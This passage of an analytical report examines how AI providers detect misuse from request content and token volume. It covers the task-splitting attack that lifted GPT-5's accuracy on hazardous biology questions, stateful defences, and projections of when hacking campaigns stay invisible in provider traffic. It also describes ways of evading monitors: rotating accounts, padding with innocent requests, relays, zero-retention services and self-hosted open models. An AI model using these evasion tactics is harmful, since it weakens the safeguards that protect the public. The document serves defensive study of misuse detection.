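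The same arithmetic explains why tips are valuable. If another company names 20 accounts and half are malicious, each account investigators check has a one in two chance of being malicious, instead of one in a million. Volume records can then help them see when the operation started and how large it became.

### Judging requests together

A content check can also fail when someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests it received from GTG-30006, an Iranian group that made malware and fake login pages. Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into smaller pieces across several sessions.

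In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works and whether a provider can detect it. They needed questions that weak models answer wrongly and well-protected models refuse, so they built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a system that produces them. Of 4,800 candidate questions, only 50 on biology passed all the filters.

In the test, a weak model without safeguards divided each question into harmless-looking parts, sent those to a strong model, and combined the replies. When asked the questions directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly, mostly because it refused. With the divided questions, the figure rose to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would have got some of them right, and making a weapon takes much more than answering them.

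Each question took at most 12 requests to the strong model. At 5,000 tokens per request, that is at most 60,000 tokens per question, too few to stand out in any measure of volume.

Brown and colleagues found that a filter that judged one request at a time did badly. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a harmful example as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open content-filtering model, scored 0.60 on the divided questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

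Brown and colleagues then tried a "stateful" defence, which takes account of a user's earlier requests. The filter rates every request, and the system keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones. A judge model then assesses those 30 together for whether the user seems to be working towards something harmful. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained filter.

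Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can push harmful requests out of a fixed window by sending many innocent ones. Large numbers of innocent requests still raised the false alarm rate considerably. They also add very little to the attacker's token use. Nine innocent requests for each of the 12 would bring the total to only 600,000 tokens.

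An AUC of 0.86 is also much weaker than the content check in the example with 100 million accounts. If the detector's scores for malicious and innocent users followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent users would catch about 21% of malicious ones, compared with 80% in the example. Among the 100,000 heaviest users, it would flag about 11 malicious accounts and 1,000 innocent ones, so about one in 90 flagged accounts would be malicious. The judge in this test was an older open model, and a newer one might do much better.

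The defence also assumes that the provider can trace each request to the user who made it. If an attacker rotates accounts, each account's list holds only part of the task. On a relay, the 30 most suspicious requests may come from several unconnected people, and the judge might mistake them for a single plot.

### When nobody keeps the text

A stateful defence needs stored requests, so it conflicts with zero data retention. A classifier can still check a request while the model is processing it, and the provider could keep a suspicion score without the text. A series of high scores might justify closer attention, but neither an investigator nor a second model could read the earlier requests.

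Anthropic found that the chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide what its scientists were asking. The request that the classifier blocked seems to have been sent by a different route. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that stored nothing.

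Hospitals, law firms and many other customers have good reasons for not wanting their text stored. But under zero data retention, a provider is left mostly with account records, so volume, timing and payment details matter more for detecting misuse, though they remain weak evidence.

A possible compromise is to have a model summarise each conversation without personal details and group similar summaries, so that analysts read about the groups instead of the conversations. This should work well for coordinated misuse, such as thousands of accounts sending the same instruction to write out Claude's reasoning. It would work poorly for a single biologist, because a group of one gives no privacy, and a system that hides small groups would hide that person too. The model also has to read the conversations, so customers who object to any analysis of their data may not accept this approach.

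### Trusted access in biology

Anthropic argues that classifiers can't solve the problem of misuse in advanced biology, because people may ask the same question to develop a vaccine or a weapon. Its classifiers allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins, and a stricter version would also have blocked people who were developing painkillers. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports for a national programme. An investigator might find that instruction suspicious, but it doesn't contain the dangerous biological knowledge that the classifiers are meant to detect.

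Anthropic therefore wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes. It would check users' identities and the institutions they work for, and keep enough data to identify misuse. Everyone else could still use the model, but with filters on the most dangerous subjects. The company calls this the only safe way to provide such capabilities.

Trusted access would also make monitoring easier by reducing the number of people to watch. If ten of the 100,000 scientists with access had harmful aims, that would be one in 10,000, compared with one in a million in the earlier example. Heavy use would be weak evidence of misuse in such a group, since scientists analysing large datasets would use many tokens anyway.

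Legitimate researchers would bear much of the burden, because they would have to apply, prove their identity and let a company store their unpublished ideas. This would be easier for a professor at a famous university than for an independent scientist or a small start-up. Researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service would presumably get no access at all, however harmless their work. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has not said how many legitimate researchers its restrictions already turn away.

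Checking institutions doesn't reveal what a project is ultimately for, either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have described their work honestly and passed an identity check. An approved account would also be worth stealing, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes.

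## Is misuse becoming easier or harder to see in compute data?

Whether a campaign shows up in a provider's totals depends on a ratio:

visibility = misuse tokens ÷ ordinary tokens

Ordinary traffic has been growing several-fold a year, so attackers who use the same number of tokens as last year are now harder to see. Misuse traffic could grow too, because agents can do longer jobs, but newer models need fewer tokens for the same job.

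### How fast ordinary traffic is growing

According to Pichai, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The total grew almost 50-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second. A misuse campaign that used the same number of tokens in May 2025 and May 2026 would therefore have made up an 85% smaller share of Google's total in the second month.

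The growth was uneven. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* puts the monthly total at 980 trillion in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that autumn. The total doubled in about a month, then took several months to grow by another third. Google's API traffic has grown more steadily. It rose from 10 billion tokens a minute to 16 billion in the quarter to April 2026, according to Thompson, and Rijo puts it at nearly 32 billion in October. At the average pace over those nine months, it would grow about 4.7-fold in a year.

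The Decoder objects that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort, not real use. This matters less for detection than for judging Google's success, because misuse has to stand out from all other tokens, useful or not. But the same campaign may now use more tokens too. Thompson estimates that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per query. If attackers switch to such a model along with everyone else, their token use grows with the total, and the 6.7-fold figure overstates how much harder their campaign has become to see.

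The source of the growth also matters, because misuse has to exceed the normal variation in traffic to be detected. If all of Google's growth had come from new users who behave independently, the variation would have shrunk relative to the total, and the detection threshold would have risen by a factor of only √6.7, or about 2.6. Heavier use by the same people doesn't shrink the relative variation in this way. Pichai reports that the Gemini app's monthly users more than doubled in the year to May while its daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so much of the growth there came from heavier use.

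Agents are also changing what a normal account looks like. Activity at all hours once suggested a script or several people sharing a login, but it can now come from one person's agent. In May, Google announced search agents that look for information around the clock and Gemini Spark, a personal agent that keeps working on Google's machines when the user's laptop is closed. By July, Spark was available in the United States and abroad.

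Heavy use is spreading among companies too. In May, more than 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed over 1 trillion tokens in the past year, and by July nearly 500 had. An alarm set at 1 trillion tokens a year would therefore have flagged about a third more customers in July than in May.

### Longer jobs

Misuse can keep its share of traffic only if attackers use more tokens each year. They might do so partly because agents can now finish much longer jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach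 up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. Under AISI's power law, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The longest feasible job's token use may therefore be growing about as fast as Google's traffic, which would keep the job's share of that traffic roughly constant. But this applies only to attackers who keep taking on the longest jobs, and someone who wants a phishing email doesn't need a 27-hour agent.

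The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it had, that could change the doubling time too.

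Real work may also be harder than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hacking probably falls between test tasks and internal company work. An agent can check for itself whether an exploit works, as in METR's tasks, but a company's live network is much messier than a test. If Naam is right, the longest attacks are using far fewer tokens than METR's trend implies.

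### Fewer tokens and smaller models

No good annual figure exists for how quickly the tokens needed for a given attack are falling, but AISI's results allow a rough comparison between models. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models can complete two-hour hacking tasks with about 80% reliability. Another recent model managed only 40-minute tasks with that budget, and four-hour tasks with 50 million tokens. If the task length it could handle followed a power law between those points, it would have needed about 16 million tokens for two-hour tasks, or about six times as many as the best models.

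AISI doesn't say how far apart these models' releases were, so this doesn't give a yearly rate. The budgets are also limits, so the models may have used less. And newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

A better model can also give attackers a reason to use more tokens. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14, while the weaker model's grew by less than three and a half hours. With a better model, an attacker can use fewer tokens on an easy target but gains more from using extra tokens on a hard one.

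Smaller models reduce the computing needed per token rather than the number of tokens. Pichai said in May that Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper and faster line, beat the earlier and larger 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, at less than half the price of comparable models from other companies. In July he said that a version specialised in finding and fixing software flaws performed comparably to "far bigger cyber models". Google is describing its own products, but its claims fit a trend Puri cites in open models, where the size needed for a fixed test score fell tenfold in a year.

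If an attacker moved to a smaller model, a cloud company that counts chip-hours would see usage fall, but a model provider that counts tokens would not. Suppose the campaign against 30 organisations, at 30 billion tokens, needed a sixth of the tokens and a model a tenth of the size. Its token count would fall to 5 billion, while its chip time would fall 60-fold, from 8,300 hours to about 140.

Ordinary users benefit from the same improvements, so the ratio of misuse to ordinary use changes only if misuse becomes more efficient faster than ordinary use does. Cheaper tokens have not reduced ordinary traffic. Pichai said many companies had used up their annual token budgets by May. Attackers may likewise spend their savings on more targets.

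### Who gets dangerous capabilities first

These trends also affect which actors a provider should watch. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the companies that spend most on training will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. In their model, a dollar buys more computing over time, and a given amount of computing yields better performance.

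This has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more actors can afford it. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. They may already have found a more dangerous capability by the time a small company can train a model with an earlier one.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 10 to 25 months. Together, these trends divide the cost of training a model to that level by two to three each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, so matching it three years later would cost roughly $3 million to $13 million. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous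 Capabilities*, call the time before others catch up a "critical period", in which governments and leading companies can prepare defences.

The 2026 hacking tests fit the first part of this argument. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the next to do so.

The misuse cases fit the second part less well. The lone hacktivist who attacked European parties and the man who ran fake news from rural Bangladesh used Claude, one through stolen keys and the other through 29 accounts, rather than waiting until they could afford to train a model. Pilz and colleagues list API access, published models and theft as ways around their assumptions. In practice, API access has been the main one, and it can end the critical period on the day a company releases its model.

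A company can preserve some of that period by not releasing a model. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model failed every time.

Monitoring the largest users of compute would therefore mostly identify the developers who create dangerous capabilities, and few of the people who misuse them. Alibaba is an exception, a large developer that also copied Claude at scale, but it spread its use over thousands of fake accounts.

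Ord, writing for the research organisation GovAI, considers what changes if progress comes from running models for longer instead of training bigger ones. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference.

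Ord thinks using more inference per task makes large-scale misuse harder, since every copy of the model needs more chips. Stealing a model's parameters also becomes less attractive, because the thief has to pay to run it. But somebody who needs only a few answers can afford a lot of inference for each, so more models become good enough. With 10,000 times the usual inference, a 500-token answer would take 5 million tokens, or about $3 of chip time with a 100-billion-parameter model. A job that normally takes a million tokens would take 10 billion and cost about $10,000 at a dollar per million tokens.

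No published case from 2025 or 2026 shows anyone reaching a dangerous capability by running a weak model for longer. The influenza researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models got mainly clerical help, although many messages differ from a long attempt at one hard question. AISI's finding that older models level off early is also evidence against longer runs making up for a weak model. Ord recognises such plateaus and says getting past them takes substantial research and engineering.

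The extortion gang that ran agents on its victims' API keys did not have to find or pay for any chips, whereas a thief who steals a model's parameters would.

Ord's scenario also assumes that training larger models stalls or advances slowly. In July, Pichai said Google had begun its most ambitious initial training run yet, for Gemini 4. Attackers can therefore get both better models and more inference per task, often from the same provider.

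### Three campaigns over two years

The effect of these trends depends on how attackers respond. Suppose that hackers use 30 billion tokens in one day on Google's services, and that misuse becomes visible at 3% of daily traffic, as it would if the standard deviation were 1% and the alarm were set at three standard deviations. The table projects Google's traffic from its May 2026 total to May 2028, assuming it either triples each year or continues to grow 6.7-fold a year.

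| | May 2026 | May 2028, tripling yearly | May 2028, 6.7-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's daily traffic | 107 trillion | 960 trillion | 4,800 trillion |
| Tokens needed to be visible in a day | 3.2 trillion | 29 trillion | 143 trillion |
| Fixed campaign | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Its share of traffic | 0.028% | 0.003% | 0.0006% |
| Campaign that grows with traffic | 30 billion | 270 billion | 1.3 trillion |
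| Its share of traffic | 0.028% | 0.028% | 0.028% |

The slower rate may be more realistic. Google's growth has already dropped from almost 50-fold a year to 6.7-fold, and Pichai said in July that a shortage of computing capacity was still holding the company back. Thompson assumes tenfold yearly growth for every large provider, which is faster than Google's latest rate.

The fixed campaign becomes 9 to 44 times harder to see. If newer models also halved the tokens it needed each year, it would use only 7.5 billion by 2028, and its share would fall by a further factor of four. Even the full 30-billion-token campaign would not stand out at a small provider handling 2 trillion tokens a day, where the threshold is 60 billion. After tripling each year for two years, that threshold would be 540 billion, 18 times the size of the campaign.

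If the second campaign's token use grew only as fast as Google's traffic, it would remain invisible in the total. To reach 3% of that traffic by 2028, its token use would have to grow about 31-fold a year if traffic tripled annually, and 69-fold a year at the faster rate. But even growing in step with traffic, the campaign could do much more harm. At a billion tokens per target, the hackers could attack 270 organisations instead of 30, or more than 1,300 at the faster rate. At today's price of $0.85 per million tokens, that would cost about $230,000 or $1.1 million respectively. With so many targets, a victim would probably notice and report the attack long before it showed up in Google's total.

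The third campaign runs an open-weight model on the attackers' own machines, so it adds nothing to any provider's traffic, whatever the growth rate. This is already possible for some attacks, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far into AISI's test network as Claude Opus 4.5. The campaign would now need 12 H100s for a month, but if better software and smaller models cut the chip time threefold each year, it would need only one or two by 2028. The attackers would still have to buy the chips and pay for electricity, but a machine with one or two H100s draws less power than a kettle.
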